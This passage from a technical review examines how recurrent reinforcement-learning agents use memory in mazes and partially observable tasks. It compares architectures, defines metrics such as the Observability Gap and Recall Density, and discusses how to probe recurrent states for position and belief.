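seven well-chosen attempts could identify the maze. From then on, the agent could follow a route stored in its weights.

Zisselman and colleagues attribute the failure on new mazes to this kind of memorization. If they are right, the agent did use its recurrent state within the episode, but the state needed to hold only which maze the agent was in, because the weights already held the layout. The weights hold no layout for a new maze. The experiment didn't read out the recurrent state, so this explanation is inferred from the scores and from what the task allows. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any claim about layout memory based only on training levels, however much the recurrent agent outperforms a feedforward one.

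Memory can make an agent memorize its training levels more. In the ordinary Maze, with everything visible and 200 training levels, Zisselman and colleagues found that adding a GRU to an agent trained on the usual reward lowered its score. The GRU also lowered the score in Jumper but had no effect in Miner. They interpret the drop as overfitting.

### Measuring the room for improvement

One way to control the comparison is to check first whether the missing information matters. Tao and colleagues call an environment memory-improvable if an agent with more information about the state scores higher than one with less, when the learning algorithm, network size and other settings are about the same. If the scores don't differ, a recurrent agent's advantage over a feedforward agent must come from something other than memory. Simple balancing tasks with noise added to the readings are a poor test,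 since agents without memory already do well on them.

A recurrent agent's score can be judged against reference scores, as in the game Battleship, where a player fires at squares of a grid to sink hidden ships. In the hardest version, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. In the "perfect memory" version, it sees a grid with all its earlier hits and misses. In the fully observable version, it also sees the ships. The score of a memoryless agent in the hardest version is the floor. The perfect-memory score is a fair target for a recurrent agent, because the grid shows only what the agent could have remembered. The fully observable score is an upper bound that is often out of reach, because memory can't reveal a ship that the agent has never hit.

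POBAX, a benchmark by Tao and colleagues, includes small grid versions of mazes from DeepMind Lab. The start and goal positions are random, and the agent sees only a 3-by-2 patch in front of it. Tao and colleagues trained three PPO-based agents with memory, with 30 runs each: plain recurrent PPO, a version with an extra training signal for partial observability, and a version with a Transformer. In every environment in the benchmark, all three scored above the agent that had only the current observation and below the agent with more information. Tao and colleagues dropped a third maze because none of the three did well on it. They attributed this to sparse rewards and difficult exploration, as well as the agent's need to work out where it is.

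This is good evidence that memory helps PPO agents in the two remaining mazes, but it doesn't show what they remember. Each numbered maze seems to keep its layout, so the weights can store the map. The recurrent state might then track the agent's position on that map, or the places it has already searched, without storing a goal it has seen. The gap in performance between these agents and the better-informed agent is also hard to interpret. The better-informed agent knows the goal's location from the start, while a searching agent can't remember the location before finding it, so some of the gap may not be due to forgetting.

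### Different memories under the same algorithm

Smirnov and Gu (2025), in *RLBenchNet*, compared seven architectures under PPO, changing only the network. The networks had roughly equal numbers of parameters, so size is unlikely to explain differences in their returns. The feedforward agent came in two versions, one given a single observation and the other a stack of four. Another architecture was Mamba-2, a recent network that carries a state from step to step, as an LSTM does, but updates it differently. Four of the nine tasks are most relevant here. Smirnov and Gu hid all velocities in CartPole (balancing a pole) and LunarLander (landing a craft), and reduced the agent's view from 7 by 7 cells to 3 by 3 in the gridworld tasks DoorKey and Memory-S11. The table gives mean returns over ten runs for the first two tasks and eight for the others.

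| Task | Feedforward, one observation | Feedforward, four observations | LSTM | GRU | Transformer-XL | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no velocities | 49 | 459 | 485 | 449 | 282 | 434 |
| LunarLander, no velocities | 17 | 190 | 124 | 205 | 245 | 43 |
| DoorKey | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Memory-S11 | not given | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In CartPole, the LSTM scored almost ten times as much as the feedforward agent that saw one observation at a time. A feedforward agent given the last four observations did nearly as well as the LSTM, because an agent can estimate velocity from two recent positions. In LunarLander, the agent with four observations beat the LSTM. Large gains from recurrence in tasks like these are evidence that a few recent frames matter, but they are little evidence that an agent could remember a goal for a hundred steps.

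Smirnov and Gu call it surprising that the simplest feedforward agent outperformed the LSTM and the GRU in DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key to open a door. The evidence is weak. The standard deviations are about 0.5, as one would expect if each run either solved the task or failed completely. With a return of about 0.96 for a solved run, the means and standard deviations fit five successful runs out of eight for the feedforward agent, four for the LSTM and three for the GRU. A difference of one or two runs could easily be chance.

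Memory-S11 is closer to a T-maze. The agent sees an object near the start, and at the far end of a corridor it must choose the matching one of two objects. The LSTM and the GRU finished at about 0.5, roughly what guessing would earn, while Mamba-2 came close to the maximum. But an LSTM trained with PPO can hold a cue, as its scores in the Endless T-Maze show, so the result is best read as a failure of training under the settings used. Smirnov and Gu used mostly default settings and a single recurrent layer, and they acknowledge that more tuning might change the comparison. Because its view is so narrow, the agent may also have to approach the first object to see it, so part of the difficulty may be learning to get the cue.

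### Paired tasks

In POPGym Arcade, Wang and colleagues built every game in two versions. One shows everything the agent needs and the other hides part of it, but both have the same rules, actions, rewards and image format. In the partly hidden Battleship, for example, a hit or miss marker is visible only while the cursor is on that square. The agent could rebuild the full picture by remembering all its observations. There are ten games, each with two versions, three levels of difficulty and two image sizes, which makes 120 environments.

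Let $\mathcal M$ be the fully observable version of a game and $\mathcal P$ the partly hidden one. $J(f,\pi,\cdot)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ with a memory $f$, and $J(\pi,\cdot)$ is the return of a policy without one. The Observability Gap is the return that an agent with memory loses when it has to infer the hidden information:

$$\text{Gap} = J(f,\pi,\mathcal M) - J(f,\pi,\mathcal P).$$

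The Memory Bias is the effect of adding a memory where nothing needs remembering:

$$\text{Bias} = J(f,\pi,\mathcal M) - J(\pi,\mathcal M).$$

A negative bias means that the memory made the agent worse, for instance because the larger network was harder to train. Putting the two definitions together gives

$$J(f,\pi,\mathcal P) = J(\pi,\mathcal M) + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap}.$$

The ordinary score on a partly hidden task therefore mixes two quantities, so agents can reach the same score in different ways. Among the seven memory architectures Wang and colleagues tested, Gated DeltaNet averaged 0.469 across the partly hidden versions of all games, and MinGRU, a simplified GRU, averaged 0.471. Gated DeltaNet's gap was 0.090 smaller, but its bias was 0.091 more negative. It was better at recovering hidden information but harder to train, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

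Navigator is the paper's most relevant game here, which requires path planning and, in the partly hidden version, some internal map. The returns below are means over five runs, and the last two columns are calculated using the definitions above.

| Difficulty | Feedforward, all visible | Feedforward, partly hidden | GRU, all visible | GRU, partly hidden | GRU's Memory Bias | GRU's Observability Gap |
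|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.88 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.44 | +0.02 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 0.86 | −0.19 | 0.75 | 0.34 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| Hard | 0.94 | −0.07 | 0.90 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.52 |

When everything is visible, the two agents score nearly the same on the easy and hard settings. The comparison on the medium setting is less certain because the GRU's runs varied a lot. When part of the game is hidden, the feedforward agent's score drops by more than a point and the GRU's by about half a point. The GRU has almost no advantage in the visible version, so extra parameters are a poor explanation for its lead in the hidden one. It evidently benefits from its history, though this makes up for only about half of the feedforward agent's loss. These agents learned by a form of Q-learning called PQN, so the table is not direct evidence about policy gradient methods.

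The Observability Gap can mislead when read alone. On the hard setting, a Transformer agent scored −0.49 in both versions of Navigator. Its gap is zero, the ideal value, even though it failed both versions. Tetris is an extreme case of negative bias. On the easy setting, the feedforward agent scored −0.23 in both versions and the GRU agent scored about −0.98 or worse, so adding a memory lowered the score far more than hiding information did.

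Averaged over the games, all seven memories had a negative Memory Bias, even though the networks had a direct connection around the memory and could in principle have ignored it when they didn't need it. When Wang and colleagues varied the size of the memory in Battleship and MineSweeper, larger memories tended to narrow the Observability Gap but worsen the Memory Bias. Enlarging an agent's memory may therefore lower its score while the agent recovers more of the hidden information.

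### Dependence on irrelevant history

To find out which past observations affect an agent, Wang and colleagues defined a measure called Recall Density. Suppose the agent has reached step $n$ and estimates the value $Q(\hat s_n, a)$ of each action $a$, where $\hat s_n$ is the output of its memory. The gradient of these values with respect to an earlier image $o_t$ measures how much they would change if the image were slightly different. Dividing by the total over all steps gives the share of each one:

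$$\delta_Q(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(\hat s_n, a)\rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(\hat s_n, a)\rVert_1}.$$

Recall Density is the average of these shares over many episodes, after rescaling each episode to run from 0 to 1. For agents that output action probabilities, the formula uses $\pi(a \mid \hat s_n)$ instead of the values.

In a fully observable game, the current image is enough to determine the value of every action, so earlier images should have no influence. But Wang and colleagues found that images from the first two thirds of the episode had a considerable influence in every fully observable game and with every kind of memory they tested. They call this "value smearing". It also appeared in a balancing task when they trained the agent to predict only the immediate reward, so the difficulty of predicting distant rewards can't be the whole cause.

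Here the agent uses information that it doesn't need. This complicates the study of memory, because an action may depend on an early observation even when the agent doesn't need it. The gradient measure is also limited because it describes the effect of very small changes, and a value can shift slightly without changing what the agent does.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested larger disturbances. They recorded episodes, added noise to a single past image, and recomputed the agent's values and preferred actions. In the balancing task, one corrupted image could still change the preferred action 50 and even 100 steps later, an effect they call recurrent state contamination. The vision layers might have caused this because they had not been trained on such noise, so a second test left the images intact and shuffled the first few in each episode. The agents' later choices still changed, even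 though each image was familiar and only the order was unusual. One of the agents in this test was a Transformer, so the weakness isn't limited to recurrent networks.

Most of these results come from PQN. Wang and colleagues repeated the main analyses with PPO on the easy versions of the games and again found negative bias, an Observability Gap and a dependence on irrelevant history. A noisy image early in an episode changed the later action probabilities of PPO agents, including one with a GRU. A smaller check on three games with DQN, another value-based method, gave similar results.

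If almost any disturbance can change an agent's actions, a change in behaviour after an edit to its recurrent state isn't enough to show that the agent was using the edited fact. The behaviour should change in the way the new content predicts, as it did when the maze-solving network headed for the location that Mini and colleagues had marked.

### When recurrence has helped

Recurrence has helped most clearly when the agent needs information that is no longer in view and that it can't recover by looking again. This is why memoryless agents guess at the end of a T-maze, and why navigation agents with neither vision nor memory almost never reach the goal. When the missing information can be inferred from the last few steps, as velocity can, a short stack of observations may work as well as recurrence.

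The reward also has to depend on the history. Zisselman and colleagues provide a neat contrast, because the GRU that harmed their reward-seeking agents in Maze was vital to agents that they trained to explore. Those agents learned with PPO from the reward

$$r_t = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{\text{NN}} \rVert_2,$$

where $s_t$ is a coarse version of the current image and $s_t^{\text{NN}}$ is one of the most similar images from earlier in the episode. The reward is high when the agent reaches a place unlike those it has already visited. The picture shows the whole maze but doesn't mark the visited cells, so an agent without memory has no way to tell a new corridor from one it has just left. With a GRU, the agents achieved over 90% of the score of a program that follows the right-hand wall. In mazes they had never seen, agents that had trained on 200 levels scored only 1.7% lower than in training.

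These agents could see the layout throughout, so they probably needed to remember only their own path. Other gains may also have little to do with goals or layouts. Irie and colleagues saw a clear benefit in only one Procgen game, Chaser, which resembles Pac-Man. The agent can eat its pursuers for a limited time after collecting a pellet, and memory lets it track how much time is left.

Finally, the agent has to be able to learn to remember, and the test has to rule out an answer memorized during training. The LSTM failed in Memory-S11 because the task required memory that training didn't produce. In the hidden maze, training did produce a memory, but it was useful only in familiar levels. Navigator comes closest to isolating the benefit of memory in a navigation task, but its detailed scores come from Q-learning. For PPO, the best-controlled evidence from mazes is the pair in POBAX, where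 an agent can gain by working out its own position without remembering a goal.

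## Returning to a goal found earlier in the episode

In a more direct test of goal memory, the agent finds the goal, is moved to another place in the same maze, and is rewarded for finding the goal again. This all happens within one episode, so the recurrent state stays intact. The goal changes place only between episodes. If the agent can't see the goal from its new starting place, it must remember where the goal was or search from scratch.

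### Timing the second search

The usual measure compares the time an agent takes to find the goal first with the time it takes on later occasions. If the agent reaches the goal $N$ times in an episode, at steps $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{\tau_1}{(\tau_N - \tau_1)/(N-1)}.$$

The ratio is the length of the first search divided by the average length of the later ones. An agent that reaches the goal at steps 300, 400, 520 and 600 takes 300 steps for the first search and an average of 100 for the later ones, so its ratio is 3.

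The ratio can be 1 because the agent searches from scratch every time, or because the goal never moved during training and the agent goes straight to the location stored in its weights every time.

A ratio above 1 doesn't prove memory either. Suppose episodes last 60 seconds, and a memoryless agent searches a maze in a fixed way that takes it to one possible goal location in 10 seconds and to another in 50. If the goal is equally often in each place, the first search takes 30 seconds on average. Episodes with the goal in the harder location have time for only one find, so all the later finds come from the easier location and take 10 seconds each. The average search time therefore falls from 30 seconds to 10 without any memory.

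Calculating the ratio within each episode removes this bias but introduces a smaller one. If every search takes either 50 or 100 steps at random, the ratio of the first search to the second is 0.5, 1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, which averages 1.125. A feedforward agent has no memory, so testing one in the same way shows how much of a speed-up can occur without it.

If the layout stays the same throughout training, a faster return is evidence of memory for the goal but not for the layout.

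### Familiar mazes

Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) ran the founding study, *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, in five first-person mazes from DeepMind Lab. In two of them, one small and one large, the goal never moved. In two others of comparable layout, also one small and one large, the goal moved to a random place at the start of each episode. The fifth, the I-maze, had a central corridor and four arms, with the goal hidden in an alcove in one of the arms. The layout of each maze stayed the same throughout training and testing.

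The agents learned with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), a policy gradient method in which several copies of the agent gather experience in parallel. A feedforward agent and a plain LSTM agent received only the camera image. A larger agent had two LSTM layers and also received its velocity, previous action and previous reward.

Some versions of the larger agent had auxiliary losses, which are training targets besides reward. One target was a coarse map of the distances to what was in view, and the other was whether the agent had returned to a place it had visited earlier in the episode. The agent rarely reaches the goal, but these targets give the network something to learn at every step.

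The table gives the average time in seconds that the highest-scoring agent of each type took to find the goal for the first time and to find it again, over 100 test episodes. The last column is for the larger agent that used its upper LSTM layer to predict distances.

| Maze | Feedforward, first / later | Plain LSTM, first / later | Larger agent with depth prediction, first / later |
|---|---|---|---|
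| Small, fixed goal | 8.8 / 8.7 | 6.1 / 5.9 | 5.9 / 5.4 |
| Large, fixed goal | 24.2 / 22.9 | 15.5 / 14.9 | 10.9 / 11.0 |
| I-maze | 9.3 / 9.0 | 15.3 / 3.2 | 8.8 / 2.5 |
| Small, random goal | 11.0 / 9.9 | 11.1 / 9.2 | 14.0 / 7.1 |
| Large, random goal | 27.3 / 28.2 | 21.5 / 29.7 | 15.4 / 15.0 |

With a fixed goal, later searches took about as long as the first, as expected if the weights stored the goal's location. The best evidence of goal memory comes from the I-maze, where the plain LSTM agent took 15.3 seconds to find the goal and then only 3.2 seconds to return to it, while the feedforward agent hardly improved. The LSTM agent was slower than the feedforward agent on the first search, which inflates its ratio of first to later search times, but it was also almost three times as fast on later searches. It had no auxiliary losses or velocity readings, so A3C alone was enough to teach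 an LSTM to return to a goal. However, the agent only had to remember which of four arms held the goal.

In the small maze with a random goal, the plain LSTM agent improved only slightly more than the feedforward agent, whose small improvement can't be due to memory. The larger agent took half as long to find the goal in later searches as in its first. Its later searches were also faster than the feedforward agent's, so its improvement can't be due only to a slow first search. But it differed from the plain LSTM agent in its inputs, size and training targets, and the table doesn't show which of these helped it remember.

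No agent became meaningfully faster in the large maze with a random goal. Mirowski and colleagues attribute this to the maze's size and difficulty. The plain LSTM agent didn't find the goal in 26 of the 100 episodes, and it evidently hadn't finished learning. Doubling the amount of training raised the average score of the five best LSTM agents from 57 to 90, still below the 103 that the larger agents with depth prediction had reached with the original amount.

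Mirowski and colleagues ran 64 experiments with randomly chosen settings for each type of agent and each maze, and analysed the best agent. The times therefore reflect A3C's best runs rather than its typical performance.

### Position in the recurrent state

Mirowski and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the agent's position from the output of its last LSTM layer. The probe chose among 50 locations in the small mazes, 135 in the large ones and 77 in the I-maze. For the feedforward agent, the probe used the features the network computed from the current image.

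In the small maze with a fixed goal, the probe was right 64.3% of the time for the feedforward agent. That agent has no memory, so the information came from the current view and from what training had encoded about the maze in its weights. The probe was right 88.6% of the time for the plain LSTM agent and 95.4% for the larger agent with depth prediction. Only the accuracy above 64.3% could be due to memory, and even that is uncertain without an untrained-network control.

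The same pattern is clearer in the small maze with a random goal. The probe was right about 51% of the time for the plain LSTM agent and 52% for the feedforward agent, so recurrence alone did not improve the probe's accuracy. For the larger agent with depth prediction, accuracy was 85.5%. As this agent moved through the maze, the probe's predictions went from uncertain to nearly perfect. They became uncertain again each time the environment moved the agent, then improved as it saw more of its surroundings. The agent seems to combine several observations to work out where it is.

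Mirowski and colleagues suggest that higher position accuracy accompanies higher reward. In the I-maze, however, the probe predicted position correctly 87.8% of the time for the plain LSTM agent but only 68.5% of the time for a larger agent that returned to the goal slightly faster. Opposite arms of the maze look almost identical and require the same turns, so an agent can do well without distinguishing every position.

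Decoding the agent's position also provides little evidence about its memory for the goal. To study that memory, Mirowski and colleagues reduced the LSTM's internal activity in the I-maze to two dimensions and coloured each point by the goal's location. The plain LSTM agent's points formed four clusters, one for each arm. Points from the larger agent's upper layer formed two clusters, each combining diagonally opposite arms that the agent reaches by the same sequence of moves. Mirowski and colleagues propose that the lower LSTM layer supplies the missing information about the current goal. The clusters show that activity varies with the goal, but the agent's views and turns also depend on which arm it keeps going to, so the clusters might reflect those instead of a stored goal.

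### Mazes the agent has never seen

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, asked how much this ability depended on a familiar layout. They generated 1,100 random mazes in DeepMind Lab and used a simplified version of the larger agent, trained with A3C and both kinds of auxiliary loss. They varied the starting place, the goal and the layout separately. They measured the ratio of search times, and also the distance the agent travelled in its later searches divided by the approximate shortest distance to the goal.

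With a fixed layout and a fixed goal, the agents took nearly the shortest path, even from random starting places. With a fixed layout and a random goal, they found the goal faster after they had found it once. The ratio of their first search time to later ones averaged above 1 across ten mazes. This extends the result of Mirowski and colleagues, who saw the effect in only one of their two random-goal mazes. But when the goal was random, the agents in the ten mazes did not take the shortest path back to it, even though they had trained in the maze and had already visited the goal.

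Dhiman and colleagues next trained agents on up to 1,000 mazes and tested them on 100 new ones. Agents trained on 100 mazes earned more reward in the new mazes than agents trained on 10, but training on 500 or 1,000 brought no further gain. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned a good general way of exploring. However, faster return to the goal did not transfer to the new mazes, where the ratio stayed near 1 and the later paths were far from the shortest. Removing the small rewards along the way or changing the wall textures made no significant difference.

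They also built two simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal. In one, the agent moved off in whatever direction it was facing and took the shorter route 50.4% of the time. In the other, its initial direction didn't favour either route, and it took the shorter one 42.6% of the time. The second figure has an uncertainty of 35 points, so it is weak evidence by itself, but neither result suggests that the agent was using what it had learned about the maze.

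When Dhiman and colleagues tested the agent trained on 1,000 mazes on ten of those same mazes, the ratio was also close to 1. The agent hadn't learned to return to the goal faster even in its training mazes. They describe the main result as a failure to transfer the use of map information to unseen mazes, but their data suggest that the agent had no such ability to transfer.

This weakens the 2016 results as evidence that the agents had learned to explore a maze, remember its layout and use it. Mirowski and colleagues had expected procedurally generated mazes to demand a lot of their agents' memory. The narrower finding, that an LSTM agent can remember a goal in a layout it knows from training, is unaffected.

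The study tested one type of recurrent agent and no feedforward agent for comparison. Without that comparison, the ratios above 1 in familiar mazes are weaker evidence of memory, because averaging ratios can produce such values without any memory. In new mazes, the ratio stayed near 1 despite this bias, which makes that result more convincing.

### Goals that the agent cannot see

In most of these mazes, an agent might recognize the goal from a distance. Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, made the goal invisible to prevent this. When the agent reaches the goal, the environment rewards it and moves it to a random place in the arena. The goal stays in the same place until the end of the 200-second episode. One version of the arena has buildings in fixed positions, and the other is empty, so the agent has to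 orient itself by the sky.

They trained all agents with IMPALA and compared two additions to a plain LSTM. The first was an external memory, which stored the network's image features and LSTM output at every step and retrieved the ten stored moments most similar to the current one. The second was a predictive loss, which trained the LSTM to predict features of upcoming images. Training alternated between a small arena and a large one, with goals only in the northwest and southeast quarters. The held-out arena in the table was medium-sized, with goals in the other two quarters. Scores are average rewards per episode, and those for trained agents are averaged over three training runs.

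| Agent | Buildings, training | Buildings, held out | Empty, training | Empty, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 9.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Plain LSTM | 27.2 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| LSTM with predictive loss | 28.5 | 2.3 | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| LSTM with external memory | 30.2 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| LSTM with both | 30.5 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 0.2 |
| Human players | 17.4 | 12.4 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

Among the buildings, the plain LSTM scored almost three times as high as the feedforward agent. Adding an external memory raised the LSTM's score by only 11%, and adding a predictive loss raised it by only 5%. In the empty arena, which had fewer landmarks, each addition raised the plain LSTM's score by more than a third, and the two together raised it by 72%. The external memory did little to help a feedforward network, which scored 9.9 with it among the buildings. Most of the benefit therefore came from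 the recurrent network, although the LSTM's own memory was evidently not ideal for the empty arena.

Higher scores could also come from better searching, since a recurrent agent can remember which parts of the arena it has already tried. Faulkner and colleagues checked search times among the buildings for the agent with both additions and found that it reached the goal faster after each successive move. It took increasingly short routes from new starting places, so it wasn't just repeating one route. They don't describe this check for the plain LSTM, but it earned 89% as much reward among the buildings, which would be hard to do without returning to the goal efficiently.

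The held-out scores are very low for every agent. With buildings, human players lost less than a third of their score in the held-out arena, while the plain LSTM lost 93%. The agents' low scores may reflect poor search rather than poor memory. An agent whose training goals were always in two quarters of the arena may have learned to search only there, much as the maze-solving network learned to head for the corner where its cheese had always been. An agent that never finds the goal has no location to remember. The size of the arena also changed, and the scores don't separate the effect of size from the effect of new goal locations.

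### Evolved agents in new mazes

Recurrent agents can improve over repeated attempts at a maze they have never seen, at least in a simpler environment. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained GRU agents on 10-by-10 grids in which about 30% of the cells were obstacles. Each agent saw only the 3-by-3 patch around it. When it reached the goal, it was returned to the start of the same maze without its recurrent state being reset. In 10,000 unseen mazes, the agents reached the goal 96% of the time, and their paths on the final attempt scored 0.92 for optimality. The agents often took detours on the first attempt and eliminated them on later ones.

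Li and Liu describe the work as meta-reinforcement learning, but they trained these agents with an evolution strategy rather than PPO or another policy gradient method. An evolution strategy creates many copies of a network with slightly different weights, lets each copy navigate, and shifts the weights towards the copies that did best. Each generation had 100,000 copies and 200 new mazes, and training took about 8,000 generations. Copies scored well if their last successful path was short, so the method selected directly for improvement within a maze. Because it doesn't backpropagate through time, it also avoids the difficulties that truncating backpropagation causes.

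The result shows that a GRU can hold enough information about a new maze to shorten the agent's route. This makes a lack of capacity a less likely explanation for the failure Dhiman and colleagues found, though their agents had to interpret first-person images, which is much harder than reading a 3-by-3 patch. The result doesn't show that a policy gradient method would find the same solution.

The test is also easier in one respect, because the agent always restarts from the same cell and can reach the goal by remembering a sequence of turns, without knowing where the goal is. It couldn't rely on a fixed sequence if it restarted from a random place.

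Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, tested whether evolved GRU agents in the same kind of maze act on what they have stored. An agent that started with an empty recurrent state most often needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When it started with a state saved after it had settled, it typically needed about 50 steps.

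The researchers looked for the useful part of the state by finding the combinations of its values that correlated best with the shapes of the agents' routes. The advantage remained when they kept only the most strongly correlated combinations and randomized the rest of the state, but disappeared when they randomized only those combinations. Li and Liu had reported the same pattern. The agents therefore used the stored information, but these results don't show whether it described the maze or only a route through it. Giving an agent a state from a different maze and checking whether it attempts that maze's route would help to show which.

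Li and colleagues trained other agents, both GRU and Mamba, with PPO on Procgen games, including Jumper and Heist. These agents kept their recurrent state over several attempts at the same level. Li and colleagues also report results for a maze agent trained with PPO, but it used a Mamba network for memory rather than a GRU. They ran the test with saved states only on the evolved GRU agents.

The main finding for the PPO agents is that the recurrent state settles into a repeating loop once the agent repeats its route, and usually returns to the loop after a small disturbance. Similar routes also have similar loops. In Jumper, the correlation between differences in routes and differences in loops was 0.75 for the GRU agent. These findings show that the routine is stable, but not that the agent finds the goal faster the second time. A network that merely responds to a repeated series of views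 might also settle into a loop, and similar routes provide similar views. Li and colleagues show that only some of the possible loops produce the actions needed to keep the route going, so the loops are more than an effect of repetition, but this doesn't establish that they contain the goal's location.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) provides more relevant evidence from PPO. Its recurrent agents foraged in ForageWorld, an environment with scattered food patches. After initially exploring, they began taking direct routes back to patches they had already visited. PPO agents without recurrence performed substantially worse. An agent that walks away from a patch can find its way back by keeping track of its own movements. This differs from the random-goal mazes, where the environment suddenly moves the agent and it has to work out where it is before it can use a remembered goal.

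## Decoding position and beliefs from the recurrent state

An agent that returns quickly to a goal has retained information from its first visit, but its search times don't show what that information is. Researchers usually use probes to find out what the recurrent state contains. They have probed simulated agents with and without vision, as well as a physical robot.

### How to build and check a probe

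To build a probe, the researcher runs the trained agent for many episodes and, at every step, records the recurrent state $h_t$ and the true value $y_t$ of some fact, such as the agent's coordinates. The researcher then trains the probe to predict $y_t$ from $h_t$ and tests it on held-out episodes and layouts. No gradient flows from the probe back into the agent, so probing doesn't alter what the agent stores.

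The simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat y_t = A h_t + b.$$

Training picks the weights $A$ and $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_t \lVert y_t - A h_t - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert^2,$$

where the second term keeps the weights small. This helps when some units hardly vary. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* uses this kind of probe on its foraging agents, with 512 numbers in the state and two coordinates to predict. A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, so if it succeeds, a single layer of the agent's own network could also read the information. A probe with several layers can find more, but it may do some of the computing itself.

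A probe can score well for reasons other than memory. The recurrent state reflects the latest observation, so the probe may be decoding only what the agent sees now. A second probe given only the current observation shows how much of the score this could explain. Random weights also mix past observations into the state, so a probe may do well even on an untrained network. If it does equally well there, the score is not evidence that training taught the agent to store the decoded information.

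A probe can score well on facts that are easy to guess. If most agents are still near the starting place at step 10, a probe can predict position accurately at that step even if the recurrent state contains no information specific to the episode. To detect this, the researcher can pair each fact with a state from the same step of another episode. Any remaining accuracy comes from regularities that the episodes share.

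A probe can also memorize its training data. Successive states in an episode are nearly alike, so randomly splitting the recorded steps puts near-copies of the test states into the training data. Testing on whole unseen episodes prevents this. If the mazes repeat across episodes, however, the probe may have learned to associate each maze's wall colours with its layout, and ruling this out requires testing on mazes that were not used to train the probe.

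In an invented example, a maze has four rooms, and the goal is equally often in each. A probe of the recurrent state identifies the goal's room correctly in 834 of 1,000 test steps, compared with 250 expected from guessing. But a probe of the current image is also right in 834. The goal is in view in 800 of the steps, and each probe is right in 784 of those. In the other 200 steps, each is right in 50, or 25%, which is the rate expected from guessing. The high overall score therefore comes from steps where the image shows the goal, and is not evidence that the agent remembers it. If the first probe were right in 150 of those 200 steps and the second in 50, the current image could not explain the difference.

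### The belief state as a target

A researcher can probe for any fact, but the belief state is the natural target. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) calls it the natural state variable for control, because the best choice of action depends on the history only through the belief. As Lambrechts and colleagues point out, it also has the same form of update as a recurrent state:

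$$b_t = f(b_{t-1}; a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad h_t = u(h_{t-1}; a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Both combine the previous summary with the latest action and observation, so a recurrent network could in principle learn to do what $f$ does.

Suppose the goal is in the left or the right room with equal probability. When the agent looks into the left room, it notices a goal there 80% of the time, and it never sees a goal that isn't there. It looks and sees nothing. By Bayes' rule,

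$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{nothing}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

If the agent looks again, with an independent chance of missing the goal, and still sees nothing, $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac56$ replace the two 0.5s. The probability falls to $\tfrac{1}{26}$, or about 4%.

The example shows why a probe for the goal's true location can mislead. After one failed look, even an agent with perfect memory can name the right room only $\tfrac56$ of the time, so an accuracy of 83% at that point would not mean that the agent had forgotten anything. Comparing the state with the belief shows whether the agent forgot information or never had the chance to learn it.

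Leeftink and colleagues propose that the recurrent state instead tracks how the value of a situation would change if the situation changed slightly. They found more of this information in the recurrent state than a linear probe could read from the state of the environment. But they trained those networks with an extra loss that pushed the recurrent state towards this quantity, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

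### Belief information in Q-learning agents

To find out whether training brings the recurrent state closer to the belief, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, used tasks whose rules they knew, so that they could compute or approximate the true belief. They measured its mutual information with the recurrent state:

$$I(h;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right].$$

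The mutual information between the recurrent state and the belief is the number of bits that one gives about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. It doesn't depend on how the network stores the belief, so it is the same for a state that holds the logarithms of the probabilities, as in the linear memory that Zhao and colleagues constructed, as for one that holds the probabilities themselves.

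To estimate it, they trained a network $F$ to give high scores to true pairs of recurrent state and belief and low scores to mismatched pairs. The training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[F(h,b)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\left[e^{F(h,b)}\right],$$

which is a lower bound on the mutual information (in natural units, which convert to bits on division by $\ln 2$).

Lambrechts and colleagues tested five gated architectures, including the LSTM and the GRU, with four training runs each. In a T-maze with a 50-step corridor, mutual information and return rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. The LSTM struggled to earn a high return and also had much less information about the belief than the other networks. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. The maze has 51 positions and two possible cues, so complete knowledge amounts to

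$$\log_2 102 = 6.67 \text{ bits}.$$

The cue accounts for only one of these bits. Position accounts for at most $\log_2 51 = 5.67$ bits, so a total of 6.5 means that the state held at least 0.83 bits about the cue. Lower totals are harder to interpret. No network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return, but a network that tracked its position perfectly could have had 5.67 bits even if it forgot the cue.

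An agent doesn't need to track its position in this maze, since it can walk forward until it sees the junction. These agents had a reason to track it anyway, because they learned by recurrent Q-learning, which trains the network to predict discounted reward. With a treasure worth 4 and a discount of 0.98 per step, the correct prediction rises from 1.46 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results from policy gradient methods but left testing them to future work. A policy network with its own recurrent state doesn't have to predict reward, so it might remember the cue but lose track of its position.

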